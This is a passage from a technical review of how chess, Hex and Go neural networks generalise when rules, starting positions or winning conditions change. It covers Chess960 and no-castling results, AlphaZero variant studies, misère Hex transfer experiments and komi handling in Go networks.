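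The Horde results make that rule unlikely. As White, the network made legal moves 94.74% of the time. At 40 moves per game, only about 29 of its 250 games would have had no illegal moves, but it won 31. Unless its games were much shorter or the errors were concentrated in a few games, play must have continued after an illegal move, perhaps with another move substituted. In that case, the fall in Chess960 mostly reflects weaker moves.

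### Replies and related tests in 2026

No independent group seems to have repeated these tests on the same network. The study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 under a new title, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*. The first version's abstract emphasised that transformers generalise to new combinations of familiar elements. The new abstract fits the results better: it still calls the network's grasp of the rules robust, but describes its strategic reasoning as "more limited".

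Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) object in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* that a fairly small network trained only on chess labels reveals little about large language models. This objection doesn't affect the conclusions about search-free chess policies. Their experiment is useful here mainly for its scoring. They tested language models on 500 common opening positions, 500 positions reached by random moves, and 500 boards with randomly placed pieces. They measured each move's loss in centipawns, capped at 1,000, and counted every illegal move as a loss of 1,000.

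With that penalty, the average can mostly reflect how often a model's moves are legal. On the random boards, at least 70% of the moves made by each GPT model tested without extended reasoning were illegal. Pleiss and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with legal moves only, and divided each model's loss by that of a player choosing legal moves at random. This partly corrects for differences in difficulty between boards. The same correction would help with the boards of Mészáros and colleagues, because chance agreement varies so much between sets.

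Pleiss and colleagues also tested Leela, with a search of two seconds per move. It lost an average of 3.9 centipawns per move in the common openings and 53.7 on the random boards. It made no illegal moves, but Leela's program only considers legal ones, so this isn't evidence that the network extrapolated the rules. The larger loss on random boards may partly reflect how sharp and lopsided they are, since a mistake there can lose hundreds of centipawns without changing who wins. The result suggests that a strong network with a short search still plays reasonable moves on boards very unlike those it trained on, but it doesn't show how much the network and the search each contributed.

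## Chess networks under changed rules

Shuffling the pieces leaves nearly all the rules of chess in place, but other variants change how the pieces may move. An existing network's ability to play these variants depends partly on whether its input can represent the new rule and whether its output has an entry for every new move.

### What a standard network can be told

No-castling chess is the easiest change to express. Leela's input includes castling rights (Chessprogramming wiki, *Leela Chess Zero*), as does ChessBench's, so a user can switch them off at the start and give the network a correct description of the game. Every position in no-castling chess is also a position in ordinary chess after both sides have lost the right to castle. However, training games hardly ever contain the full starting array without castling rights, because a side normally loses them by moving its king or rooks.

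The castling-rights input cannot represent a ban on castling that lasts only for the first ten moves. If the rights are switched off, the input does not show that castling will become legal later, so the network may move its king and lose the chance to castle. The network may prepare to castle too early if the rights are left on.

If pawns can advance only one square at a time, the network's input doesn't change. The program can filter out the double step, but the network still evaluates each position as if the double step were legal.

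New moves also need entries in the network's policy output. Leela's original policy output had 1,858 entries, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022). This matches the 1,792 ways a queen or a knight can move between two squares, plus 66 for promotions. If pawns could advance two squares from anywhere, a pawn move from b4 to b6 would already have an entry, because a rook can make the same move, but the network would never have trained on a pawn making it. A double step from b6 to b8 would promote the pawn, and no entry specifies the new piece for that move. Leela's board record also marks en passant captures only by file, which would no longer be enough because one side's double steps could end on different ranks.

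In Chess960 the input shows where the pieces stand, but castling needs a new encoding. The king and rook finish on the same squares as in standard chess, wherever they started. A king on f1 that castles towards the h-file lands on g1, so its start and end squares don't distinguish castling from an ordinary king move. Chess programs therefore commonly write Chess960 castling as the king capturing its own rook. The input must also identify which rook can castle, because a side may have two rooks on the same side of its king and the right to castle with only one.

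### How Leela gained Chess960 support

Leela's early training games apparently all began from the standard starting position. In July 2018, a user of the project's forum asked for a trial run with shuffled starting positions in *An appeal for a test cycle of training Leela using chess960* (2018). Someone replied that the standard position is a human bias, so shuffled positions would suit a program meant to learn without human knowledge.

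Some Leela-based programs played Chess960 before Leela's training data could represent its castling rules. In the April 2020 forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?*, Dietrich Kappe mentions two playing the variant on Lichess with version 0.24. Version 0.25 added a training format that can encode Chess960 castling, and the Leela Chess Zero project announced that training on the variant could start.

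The developers had already trained a small Chess960 network to test the code. A user in the thread found it weak compared with Leela's standard play, and another objected that it had trained for only a day. After trying a standard Leela network in the related program Allie, the first user had guessed that Chess960 training would add 100 to 150 Elo. He expected the benefit to come early in the game, since later positions closely resemble those in standard chess. No published match seems to have tested this.

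Leela's main training at first included Chess960 positions only briefly. Nay Lin Tun (2020), in *Leela doing well in chess 960 in TCEC!*, writes that the T60 run included a few, but that the developers stopped using a set of prepared starting positions because it brought no improvement. The thread also quotes a Leela developer, Tilps, who says that the network had seen some positions from TCEC's first Chess960 event but was "still clueless about the specifics of FRC castling" and, for example, could not identify which of the opponent's rooks could still castle. Tilps also questioned whether the network then playing in TCEC had trained on any of those games.

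This describes a type of mistake, and there appears to be no published example of a specific shuffled position that a standard Leela network misjudged. The thread's other evidence is game results. One user reports that older networks performed more than 50 Elo worse in Chess960 than in standard chess. Another points out that Leela drew all six of its games with Ethereal, an engine it led by 200 Elo in standard chess. With that lead, Leela would be expected to score about 4.6 points from six games rather than 3, but six games are too few to prove a decline.

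Starting positions that a network misjudges should be easy to look for. Barthelemy found that Stockfish 17.1 evaluates the 960 starting positions at an average of 0.33 pawns in White's favor, with a spread of 0.12. The standard position scores 0.28. A tester could evaluate each position with a standard Leela network and search more deeply wherever the network's estimate falls far outside this narrow range.

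### Leela against Stockfish in Chess960

Leela has reached most of TCEC's Chess960 finals and lost each of those to Stockfish, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Each final had 50 games. In some of them, the organisers shuffled White's and Black's pieces independently, so the two sides started with different arrangements.

| Final | Arrays | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's score |
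|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Same | 0, 42, 8 | 42% |
| December 2021 – January 2022 | Same | 9, 28, 13 | 46% |
| July 2022 | Same | 13, 20, 17 | 46% |
| July – August 2022 | Different | 9, 23, 18 | 41% |
| May 2023 | Same | 12, 23, 15 | 47% |
| May – June 2023 | Different | 7, 33, 10 | 47% |
| November – December 2023 | Different | 10, 29, 11 | 49% |
| June – July 2024 | Different | 14, 16, 20 | 44% |
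| February 2025 | Different | 12, 25, 13 | 49% |
| September – October 2025 | Different | 14, 18, 18 | 46% |

Leela did not reach the finals of 2019 or March 2021. It also appears to have missed the spring 2026 final, in which Stockfish beat Torch.

Leela scored 45.7% over these ten finals and 44.6% over the nine standard-chess finals that the two programs played between August 2020 and September 2025. The closest comparison is from 2024, when Leela used the same program version and BT4 network in both finals, scoring 43% in the standard final and 44% in the Chess960 final that followed.

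It is therefore unclear whether shuffled starts hurt Leela more than Stockfish, though they may have hurt both. In the 2020 thread, a user remarks that Stockfish's new neural network had not trained on Chess960 either and added almost no strength in that variant. TCEC also starts its standard finals from chosen openings, many of which favor one side, so the two percentages are less comparable.

These results are for the whole program, including its search. Chessdom reports that Leela's developers changed the search for the 2022 Chess960 leagues, with apparent success. The transformers of Ruoss and colleagues and of Mészáros and colleagues, which play without search, did lose strength against other programs in Chess960.

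### AlphaZero retrained for nine sets of rules

The most detailed study of changed chess rules is *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* by Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020). To find out which variants would make good games for people, they trained a separate AlphaZero network from scratch for standard chess and for each of nine variants.

Each network trained for a million steps on batches of 4,096 positions from self-play games with 800 simulations per move. Training sampled each self-play position 0.12 times on average, which implies that self-play generated about 34 billion positions for each set of rules. Tomašev and colleagues had no established opponents to test the finished networks against, so they assumed the networks were similarly strong. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the study, assessed the style of play.

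Each network then played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move. The table gives White's score at both speeds and the estimated values, in pawns, of a knight, bishop, rook and queen.

| Rules | White, 1 s | White, 1 min | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 51.8% | 50.8% | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 53.3% | 51.3% | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
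| No castling for ten moves | 51.0% | 50.4% | 3.14 | 3.40 | 5.37 | 9.85 |
| Pawns move one square only | 51.6% | 50.3% | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Stalemate wins | 53.0% | 51.1% | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Torpedo: double pawn steps anywhere | 56.8% | 54.0% | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Semi-torpedo: double steps from a pawn's first two ranks | 53.6% | 50.9% | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.30 |
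| Pawns may step back | 51.1% | 50.1% | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Pawns may step sideways | 52.8% | 50.5% | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |
| Players may capture their own pieces | 52.6% | 50.8% | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 |

A score of 54.0% means that White won eight more games in every hundred than it lost. Torpedo, Semi-torpedo, no-castling and stalemate-wins chess had the fewest draws at both speeds, while the variants with one-square pawns or backward pawn steps had the most. Draws became more common in every variant when the program had a minute per move, which suggests that the starting positions may all be drawn with perfect play.

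To estimate piece values, Tomašev and colleagues fitted a simple model to the one-second games. It predicts the result of a game as

tanh(w₀ + w₁d₁ + … + w₅d₅)

where each d is one side's lead in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks or queens. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives the values in the table. The model ignores where the pieces stand, but its values for standard chess come out close to the traditional ones.

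These values show where a network trained on standard chess would misjudge material. A rook is worth far more than three pawns in standard chess, but about the same as three pawns if pawns can step sideways. Under that rule, the network's policy might still avoid trading a rook for three pawns because it learned the standard values.

A rule change can also remove the reason to avoid a move. In one line from a variant where pawns can advance only one square at a time, Black moves a knight to a5 while the other is on c5. This would lose a piece in standard chess, because White could attack both knights by advancing a pawn from b2 to b4. Under the new rule that advance is illegal, so the knight is safe. A network trained on standard chess would score the move as if the fork were still possible.

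The retrained networks used most of the new moves often. Sideways pawn steps occurred in 99.6% of games that allowed them and made up 11.4% of all moves. Double pawn steps occurred in 94% of Torpedo games, and 28.7% of those games included a promotion by double step. When self-capture was legal, only 52.5% of games included one, usually of a pawn. A policy that never considered the new moves would therefore miss options in nearly every game under the first two rules and in about half the games under self-capture.

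Some of the new moves had no purpose. About 1% of self-captures removed the player's own queen, mostly in positions that were already won. In stalemate-wins chess, 37.2% of decisive games ended in stalemate, partly because AlphaZero often gave stalemate where it could also have given checkmate. Its training had not rewarded faster wins, so this looks like another case of the saturation problem. A tester who counts new moves to measure adaptation would need to exclude these moves.

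### How far the opening preferences moved

Tomašev and colleagues also compared what the networks prefer before any search. They sampled opening sequences from one network's policy p and measured how much less probable these were under another policy q:

D(p‖q) = average of [log p(sequence) − log q(sequence)]

D is zero if the two policies agree completely. When openings were sampled from each restricted variant's policy and compared with the standard policy, D was 2.5 for stalemate-wins chess, 7.2 for no castling in the first ten moves, 13.2 for no castling at all and 20.3 for one-square pawns. The openings were 20 half-moves long, so a D of 13.2 means that a typical move is e^(13.2/20), or about 1.9, times as probable under the no-castling policy as under the standard one. The ratio is about 2.8 for one-square pawns and only 1.13 for stalemate-wins chess.

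When the rules add moves, this comparison would give an infinite value, because the standard policy gives the new moves no probability. Tomašev and colleagues instead sampled standard openings and measured how improbable they had become under the new rules. The result was 24.2 for sideways pawn steps, 11.9 for Torpedo and 5.2 for self-capture.

First moves show the same shift. With one-square pawns, the policy puts 60% of its probability on advancing the c-, d-, e- or h-pawn one square, while the standard policy gives those four moves 13%. In Torpedo, advancing the d-pawn two squares gets 66%, compared with 38% in standard chess. This is the most probable first move in both games, so keeping the standard preference would do no harm here.

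A rule change can also make specific openings much worse. In standard chess, the Chigorin Defence is a slightly inferior but playable reply to White's d-pawn opening. When pawns can step sideways, White won every game from this opening in a small sample played at one minute per move. Black lost slowly, for strategic reasons, with no quick tactical refutation, so a short search would struggle to correct the mistake of choosing this opening.

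### Chess without castling

Banning castling changes the opening most. Kramnik observes that late middlegames and endgames keep their usual patterns, which is unsurprising because both kings have moved by then in most games.

When White opens with the e-pawn in standard chess, AlphaZero strongly prefers to reply with the Berlin Defence, in which White castles on move four. This opening disappears when castling is banned, and AlphaZero's play becomes more varied. In standard chess, its policy concentrates on a few lines, and the next 20 half-moves have the variety of about 20 billion equally likely sequences. Without castling, they have the variety of 810 billion, about 40 times as many.

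The clearest example of a developing move that loses part of its purpose comes from a blitz game at a no-castling tournament in Chennai in January 2020. On move four, White brought the king's knight to f3. This is a natural move in standard chess, where it also helps prepare castling by clearing a square between king and rook. AlphaZero rates it as an imprecision when castling is banned. It gives a higher rating to putting the knight on e2, advancing the f-pawn to f3 and sheltering the king behind it on f2, a plan that a knight on f3 blocks by occupying the pawn's square.

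Moving the knight to f3 can still be a good move without castling, because it develops a piece and helps control the centre. White plays it by move five in all three of AlphaZero's published main lines for no-castling chess. A tester looking for leftover habits would therefore need to pick positions in which the king needs pawn cover on f3, rather than count every knight move to that square.

The retrained network secures its king in several ways:

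- **A short walk along the back rank.** The king steps to f1 and then to g2, behind a pawn on g3, or to g1. Black does the same on the other side of the board.
- **Castling by hand.** In one line the rook moves to f1 and the king goes to f2 and then g1. White reaches the normal castled arrangement in three moves instead of one.
- **Bringing the rook out at the side.** The rook's pawn advances two squares, and the rook comes out through h3. This solves the problem of a king on g1 that shuts its own rook in the corner.

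Pushing the rook's pawn early is usually suspect in standard chess because it weakens the castled king. In this variant, Kramnik pushed it on his first move as Black against Boris Gelfand. He also thinks that starting with the f-pawn, which is not a great idea in standard chess, may now be one of White's better first moves because it makes room for the king to walk to safety.

Getting the king to safety also becomes harder to time. Castling takes one move and is often routine, but walking the king to safety takes several, and the player must decide whether to develop the other pieces first. According to AlphaZero's analysis, both players got this wrong in the Chennai game. Black should have prepared to move the king on move seven instead of playing a quiet pawn move, and White should have moved the king on move ten instead of advancing in the centre. In two of AlphaZero's three main lines,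 one of the kings is still on its starting square after 20 moves.

Delaying castling changes the moves before it but not its purpose. In the variant that bans castling for the first ten moves, AlphaZero plays slow, closed openings and usually castles soon after the ban ends. The better policy in this variant is to wait, but if a network's input marks castling as permanently unavailable, nothing in that input would favour waiting.

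### What standard networks do without castling

Tomašev and colleagues do not report any games in which their standard network played a variant, so their results do not show how it would play under changed rules. The networks they trained for the new rules show only how play should change. The figure of 13.2 for no-castling chess does not test the standard network under the new rules either. It compares the openings of the standard and no-castling policies, but the standard policy was apparently still choosing moves under standard rules, so some of the difference is the probability it gave to castling.

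In the forum thread *AlphaZero No Castling Chess*, a user ran a closer test by having two standard Leela networks from different training runs play each other, with search, for 200 games under each set of rules. In standard chess, the stronger network won 39, lost 4 and drew 157. Without castling, it won 43, lost 4 and drew 153. The stronger network kept its lead, and the share of draws fell only from 78.5% to 76.5%, which could easily be chance.

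The user took this as a sign that competent play without castling remains drawish, but both networks had learned from standard chess and could share the same weaknesses. If both put a knight on f3 when a pawn should go there, neither gains from the other's mistake and the score doesn't change. Only an opponent trained for no-castling chess, or an independent deep search, could reveal a shared weakness.

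In the same thread, Laskos (2019) had two conventional engines, Stockfish 9 and Komodo, play 1,000 games from common no-castling openings, and White scored 68.5%. In AlphaZero's self-play games at one second per move, White scored only 53.3%. One possible reason is that programs designed for standard chess defend Black's exposed king badly. But the openings differed, and Laskos had also set Komodo to avoid draws when it played White, so the comparison can't establish why the gap is so large.

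No study appears to have compared a standard policy with a retrained one, move by move, in no-castling positions. The experiment would take little work, because the standard network's input already includes castling rights, and ordinary Stockfish can evaluate the moves with those rights turned off. A tester could start with the Chennai position, just before White's knight went to f3, and compare the policy's probability for that move with castling rights on and off. If the probability barely changes while a deep search ranks keeping f3 free for the pawn higher, that would be one documented case of the policy still favoring a developing move after part of the reason for it is gone. Testing more positions of the same kind would show whether this happens regularly.

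## When the winning condition itself changes

Most of the rule changes so far kept checkmate as the goal. A sharper test is to change only which result wins, leaving the board and the legal moves the same. The extreme case is the misère version of a game, in which the result that used to win now loses.

### A line of three that loses

In this noughts-and-crosses position it is X's turn, and the letters mark the empty squares.

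| X | X | a |
|---|---|---|
| O | O | b |
| O | c | X |

| X's move | If a line of three wins | If a line of three loses |
|---|---|---|
| a | X wins at once | X loses at once |
| b | O wins by playing a | O plays c, and X must complete the top row and loses |
| c | O wins by playing a or b | O must play a or b, completes a line either way and loses |

The only winning move, a, is now the fastest way to lose, although the board has not changed. A search-free policy that receives only the positions of the noughts and crosses will give the same move probabilities under both rules, so if it learned the ordinary game well, it will still play a.

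Reversing the policy's preferences would not fix it. Moves b and c both lose in the ordinary game, so a perfect value estimate scores them equally, and the reversed estimate rates both as wins. But b also loses under the misère rule. Forbidding any move that completes a line prevents the immediate loss but leaves the policy with no sound basis for choosing between b and c. A search three half-moves deep solves the position because it reaches the end of the game in every possible continuation, which is rarely possible on a larger board.

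### Moving a network into another game

Networks do not normally transfer between very different games. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that an AlphaZero network trained for chess cannot play Go well. In an early attempt at automatic transfer, Kuhlmann and Stone compared the formal rules of games to find related ones and reuse their value functions (*Graph-Based Domain Mapping for Transfer Learning in General Games*, 2007).

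Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, transferred complete networks, with both policy and value outputs. They used Ludii, a system that describes more than 500 board games in a common language. Ludii gives a network a stack of grids, called channels, each recording one kind of fact about every cell, such as whether it holds one of the first player's pieces. Their program matches channels that mean the same thing in both games and copies the weights attached to them. It does the same for the channels that represent moves. The layers in between carry over unchanged. They process the board in small patches, so they work on boards of any size.

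The matching ignores differences in the rules. If two games have the same board and pieces but different goals, the second game's network is therefore an exact copy of the first's, and nothing in its input indicates that the goal has changed.

The main experiments covered nine games, with two to six variants of each. Soemers and colleagues trained one network per variant for 20 hours on eight graphics processors. Each network then played 300 games in every other variant of its game against the network trained on that variant. They repeated the matches after training the transferred network for another 20 hours on the new variant.

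Both sides searched with 800 simulations per move, so the results reflect a network and a search together. Czech (2019) explains in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Crazyhouse* that such a search uses the game's true result, and therefore the new objective, only when it reaches a position where the game is over.

| Trained on | Played | Score without further training | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
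| Hex, 11×11 | Hex, 13×13 | 100% | 100% |
| Hex, 11×11 | Hex, 9×9 | 30.3% | 71.0% |
| Hex, 13×13 | Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 40.0% |
| Breakthrough, 8×8 | Breakthrough, 10×10 | 77.0% | 92.7% |
| Breakthrough, 10×10 | Breakthrough, 8×8 | 0.3% | 64.3% |
| Broken Line, three to win | Four to win | 5.7% | 46.7% |
| Broken Line, four to win | Three to win | 19.3% | 50.0% |
| Broken Line, five to win | Six to win | 49.7% | 50.0% |
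| Broken Line, six to win | Five to win | 47.2% | 49.8% |
| Hex, 11×11 | Misère Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 98.3% |
| Misère Hex, 11×11 | Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 45.3% |
| Hex, 19×19 | Misère Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 3.3% |
| Misère Hex, 11×11 | Hex, 19×19 | 0% | 21.7% |

In Hex, players take turns placing stones, and each tries to join two opposite sides of the board with a chain. In Breakthrough, they race to get a piece to the far side. In Broken Line, they try to make diagonal lines.

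Networks often did well on a larger board than the one they had trained on, but this was partly because their opponents were weak. Games on a large board last longer and each position takes more computation, so a network gets less training in 20 hours.

### Longer and shorter lines

In Broken Line, a network trained with a winning line of three scored only 5.7% when the winning line changed to four, while a network trained with four scored 19.3% when it changed to three. A line of four always contains a line of three, so a network that learned to make four will also make three, though it may miss a quicker win or fail to block a threat in time. The network trained with three had no training games in which play continued after a line of three.

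The scores near 50% for lines of five and six are harder to interpret. They could mean that the two goals require much the same moves. Scores would also be near 50% if most games were drawn, since a draw seems to count as half a win. Draws may be common because a diagonal line of six should be easy to block on a 9×9 board.

In Yavalath and Squava, four in a row wins but three in a row loses, so a player has to leave a gap in the line and then fill it to make four at once. In Gomoku, where five in a row wins, a row of three is a normal step towards victory. A Gomoku network without further training scored 1.3% in Yavalath and 2.7% in Squava. The Squava network had already trained under Yavalath's rule against three in a row, yet it scored only 2.0% in Yavalath, so that rule may not explain the low scores. Squava uses a square board and Yavalath a hexagonal one, and that difference alone could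 account for them.

### No wins in 300 games of misère Hex

The misère result has a better control. The network trained on ordinary 11×11 Hex lost all 300 games of misère Hex on the same board, yet it won every game of ordinary Hex on two larger boards it had not trained on. Changing the goal evidently hurt its play much more than changing the board.

The opposite transfer, from misère Hex to ordinary Hex, gives stronger evidence. The misère network lost every game on the 19×19 board to the Hex network trained on that board, which was itself weak enough to lose every game there to the 11×11 Hex network. The misère network was probably avoiding the connections that now win, rather than just playing weakly, but Soemers and colleagues report only the scores, not the moves.

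The search couldn't compensate, probably because games of Hex are long. An 11×11 board has 121 cells, so most simulations stop at unfinished positions until the game is nearly over. The ordinary value network should rate these positions more highly when the player is closer to connecting. The search therefore leads towards a losing chain and detects the loss only near the end. Avoiding the last stone of the chain only delays the result, because Hex cannot end in a draw.

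Unfamiliar positions may also have contributed, because both sides avoid connecting in misère Hex and the board fills up more than in ordinary Hex. A useful control would be to run the same search without a trained network. If it beat the search with the ordinary Hex network, the preferences learned from ordinary Hex would be worse than having none.

None of these matches used a search-free policy. Such a policy would probably do no better under an inverted goal, since it could not even detect a finished game, as search can.

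### Does the old network help learning?

*Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2024) defines transfer as helpful if the fine-tuned network scores above 50% against one trained only on the new game, and harmful if it scores below 50%. By this measure, training on ordinary Hex helped greatly with misère Hex, which reverses the winning condition. The 11×11 network won no games before fine-tuning and scored 98.3% after 20 hours of misère training.

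A plausible explanation is that players in both games need to see which stones are connected. The network can keep that knowledge and learn to draw the opposite conclusion from it. Soemers and colleagues also tried resetting the final layers before the policy and value outputs, so that fine-tuning would start from less biased moves. The 11×11 network still scored 93.0%. This fits the idea that the useful knowledge lies in the earlier layers, and that the harmful preference can be removed without losing that knowledge.

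Both networks trained for the same time on misère Hex, but the transferred one trained for 40 hours in total. The comparison therefore helps someone who already has a Hex network decide whether to start from it. It doesn't show that training on ordinary Hex first is better than spending all 40 hours on the misère game. It also doesn't show that the old network needed only a little retraining, because Soemers and colleagues do not report how it played after one or two hours.

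Transfer did not always help. The 19×19 Hex network scored 3.3% after fine-tuning on misère Hex, and resetting its final layers lowered this to 0.7%. The changed goal may not be the cause, or at least not the only one. In Diagonal Hex, where only diagonally adjacent stones connect, a network moved from a 19×19 board to an 11×11 board scored 0% after fine-tuning, even though the goal was the same.

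Changing the type of connection also hurt performance. All five Diagonal Hex networks scored below 30% after fine-tuning on ordinary 11×11 Hex. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of connection may differ too much. They also suggest that the value output may have been badly calibrated, because ties are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex.

Single scores from these experiments should be read with caution, however. Soemers and colleagues repeated the transfers between different games with networks adjusted to the same width. The Hex and Diagonal Hex networks were already the same size, so for them the repeat appears to be a second training run. The 7×7 Diagonal Hex network scored 15% on 11×11 Hex in the first run and 56% in the second. On misère Hex, it scored 49% in the first run and 9% in the second. With 300 games per match, chance in the games can't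 explain such large differences, so the results of training must vary a great deal. Some failures did recur. The 13×13 Diagonal Hex network won no games of 13×13 Hex in either run.

The benefit of transfer to misère Hex looks more dependable. The ordinary 9×9 and 11×11 networks were each fine-tuned with and without resetting the final layers, and all four versions scored between 93% and 98%. But they all played against the same misère network, and if that network's training went badly, all four scores are too high.

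*General Board Game Concepts* (2021) attributes some harmful transfer to differences in goals or best strategies, and suggests predicting whether a network's policy, its value function or only its learned features will transfer. Misère Hex looks like a case for keeping only the features.

### How quickly a network learns an inverted goal

McEwan and Thielscher, in *Knowledge Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Agents in General Game Playing*, measured the speed of learning directly. They used a version of AlphaZero that can learn any game from its formal rules. After every 50 rounds of training, it played 50 games against a tree search without a network, with two seconds per move. They counted the training rounds it needed to win a fixed number of those games.

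| New game | Change of goal | Rounds with an old network | Rounds from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-4 Zig Zag | A zigzag of four also wins | 150 | 400 |
| Connect-5 | Five in a row instead of four | 500 | 2,700 |
| Breakthrough Suicide | The old winning result loses | 150 | 1,500 |

The old Breakthrough network therefore reached the target in a tenth of the time, even though its goal had been inverted. These figures overstate the benefit, because McEwan and Thielscher obtained them after trying several settings. The network also had an advantage from the start of training. This is consistent with the Hex results, because its advantage was over an untrained network, whereas the Hex networks faced opponents that had already trained on the new goal.

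Inverted Connect-4 was harder. A half-trained source network worked better than a fully trained one, and resetting the layer that outputs moves worked better than keeping it. Both methods reduce how much the network has to unlearn. When the old and new goals were similar, as in Connect-5, a fully trained source network and an intact move layer worked better.

McEwan and Thielscher also distilled several expert networks into one and used it as the starting point. This method outperformed the other transfer methods in 14 of 16 variants, but it slowed learning of inverted Connect-4 when none of the experts had been trained on an inverted game. When some of the experts had been trained on inverted versions of Nim, the combined network learned inverted Nim without noticeable harm. Varying the goal during training thus seems to leave a network less specialized to any one goal.

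### Chess with other goals

The rule imagined earlier, under which a king on a central square wins, is used in a popular variant called King of the Hill. CrazyAra, an open-source program for chess variants, has learned to play it, according to the program's documentation. According to Lichess' *Release of MultiAra and Working With CrazyAra Engines*, a later version called MultiAra uses a separate network for each variant. Training began with human games of the variant, so these networks had not learned an earlier objective that could carry over. The stalemate-wins network of Tomašev and colleagues also started from scratch.

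In Atomic chess, where a capture also destroys the surrounding pieces, MultiAra often promotes several unnecessary queens before it wins. Leela does the same under ordinary rules. Saturation is the more likely cause in both programs, though MultiAra's fault could be mistaken for a habit from ordinary chess.

Antichess would be a much stronger test of whether a policy still plays for its old goal. *10 Chess Variants You Should Try*, from USCF Sales, explains that a player can win by running out of pieces or legal moves, and that the king can be captured like any other piece. Droste and Fürnkranz, who call the game Suicide Chess, used self-play to learn its piece values and found them quite different from those in standard chess. A policy trained on standard chess would therefore often make a mistake by avoiding the loss of its queen.

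No study appears to have measured how often a standard chess network makes this mistake in antichess. Captures are compulsory in antichess and often leave only one legal move, so a useful test would use positions where no capture is available and a deep antichess search recommends offering a piece. Both kings should still be on the board, so that the position resembles those the network was trained on and only the goal has changed.

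## Komi and handicap in Go networks

Go allows a much smaller change to the winning condition than misère play. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives komi, points added to White's score at the end of the game. Changing the komi changes the lead Black needs to win, but not the board, the stones or the legal moves. AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, and Leela Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaGo Zero, trained only at a komi of 7.5. Neither network receives the komi as an input, so its policy and value outputs are always for a komi of 7.5.

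### A seven-point lead that wins or loses

Suppose a game is almost over and Black leads by 7 points on the board. Black wins by half a point if komi is 6.5 and loses by half a point if it is 7.5. A network trained only at 7.5 receives the same input in both cases and rates the position as lost for Black, which is wrong at 6.5. If the real komi is 0.5, as in many handicap games, the network is wrong about every finished position in which Black leads by 1 to 7 points.

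This can produce a move that suits the old komi but not the new one. Suppose Black can either play safely and keep a 7-point lead before komi, or start a fight that raises the lead to 9 points 30% of the time and otherwise cuts it to 5. At a komi of 7.5, Black should fight, because safe play always loses. At 6.5, safe play always wins, and the fight loses 70% of the time. A policy trained at 7.5 would still favor the fight. A tree search that scores games with the correct komi can fix this only where it reaches the end of the game, as in misère Hex.

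### Slack play when ahead, desperate play when behind

Win-or-loss training has side effects even at the komi a network trained on. A win by half a point earns the same reward as a win by forty, so the value output saturates once a win is nearly certain, and the network's lead shrinks during the endgame. The same saturation occurs in Leela's slow chess wins.

Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, compared two programs' winning margins on a 9×9 board. A strong Leela Zero network played 200 games as White against a weaker network and won them all. Their program, SAI, set to aim for a larger margin, won 194 of 200 games against the same opponent. Two strong amateurs then judged 20 games from each set without knowing which program had won them. They estimated the average winning margin at 6.3 points for Leela Zero and 16.0 for SAI. They found no inferior moves by the winner in 11 of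 Leela Zero's games and 18 of SAI's.

Leela Zero won every game, so it had nothing to correct under its training objective, which was to win. SAI lost six games, although the judges considered its play cleaner. The two programs used different networks, so the six losses don't measure how much aiming for points lowers the chance of winning. Giving away points in a safely won game is an error only if the margin counts or the lead is smaller than the network estimates.

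In a handicap game, Black places two or more stones before White's first move. White starts so far behind that the program playing White estimates a near-zero chance of winning for every move. The differences between these estimates are mostly noise, so the program may play hopeless threats that only lose more points. The choice of move can still affect the result because Black, who receives the handicap for being the weaker player, will probably make mistakes. Every move would lose only if Black replied perfectly. If steadier moves would win more games against such an opponent, the hopeless threats are errors even when the only objective is to win.

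### Dynamic komi

An early remedy was dynamic komi. The program gives the side that is behind imaginary points until the position looks roughly level, searches for the best move under that adjusted komi, and updates the komi as the game goes on. When the program is ahead, this makes it defend its points, because it needs them to win under the adjusted komi. But the komi has to return to its real value in time. Otherwise a losing program may settle for a narrow defeat, and a winning one may take risks for points it doesn't need.

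Older Go programs could use dynamic komi because they played out many random games from a position and counted the points in each. A network without a komi input gives the same value whatever komi the program pretends to use. Morandin and colleagues consider early attempts to target the score, including dynamic komi, quite inaccurate because they predate modern deep learning. They also mention a later network with 41 separate win probabilities, one for each whole number of extra points from −20 to 20. They object that each self-play game had to train all 41 outputs and that no one had tested the results against professionals.

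### SAI's win-probability curve

SAI replaces the single value with a curve that gives the win probability for any komi. For the player to move, the probability is

1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + k + x)))

where k is the komi, positive if that player is White and negative if Black, and x is any number of extra points. The network predicts only α and β. α is the lead it expects on the board, and β is how steeply the probability changes with each point. A high β means that the score is nearly settled.

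In the example above, with Black to move and α = 7, the curve gives Black these chances:

| | Komi 6.5 | Komi 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Much still open (β = 0.5) | 56% | 44% |
| Nearly settled (β = 5) | 92% | 8% |

The curve also shows why imaginary points help. Suppose White is 20 points behind after komi, β is 0.3, and one move gains 3 points more than another. The better move raises White's winning chance from 0.25% to 0.61%, a difference that a search would have trouble detecting. With 20 imaginary points added to White's score, the better move raises the chance from 50% to 71%.

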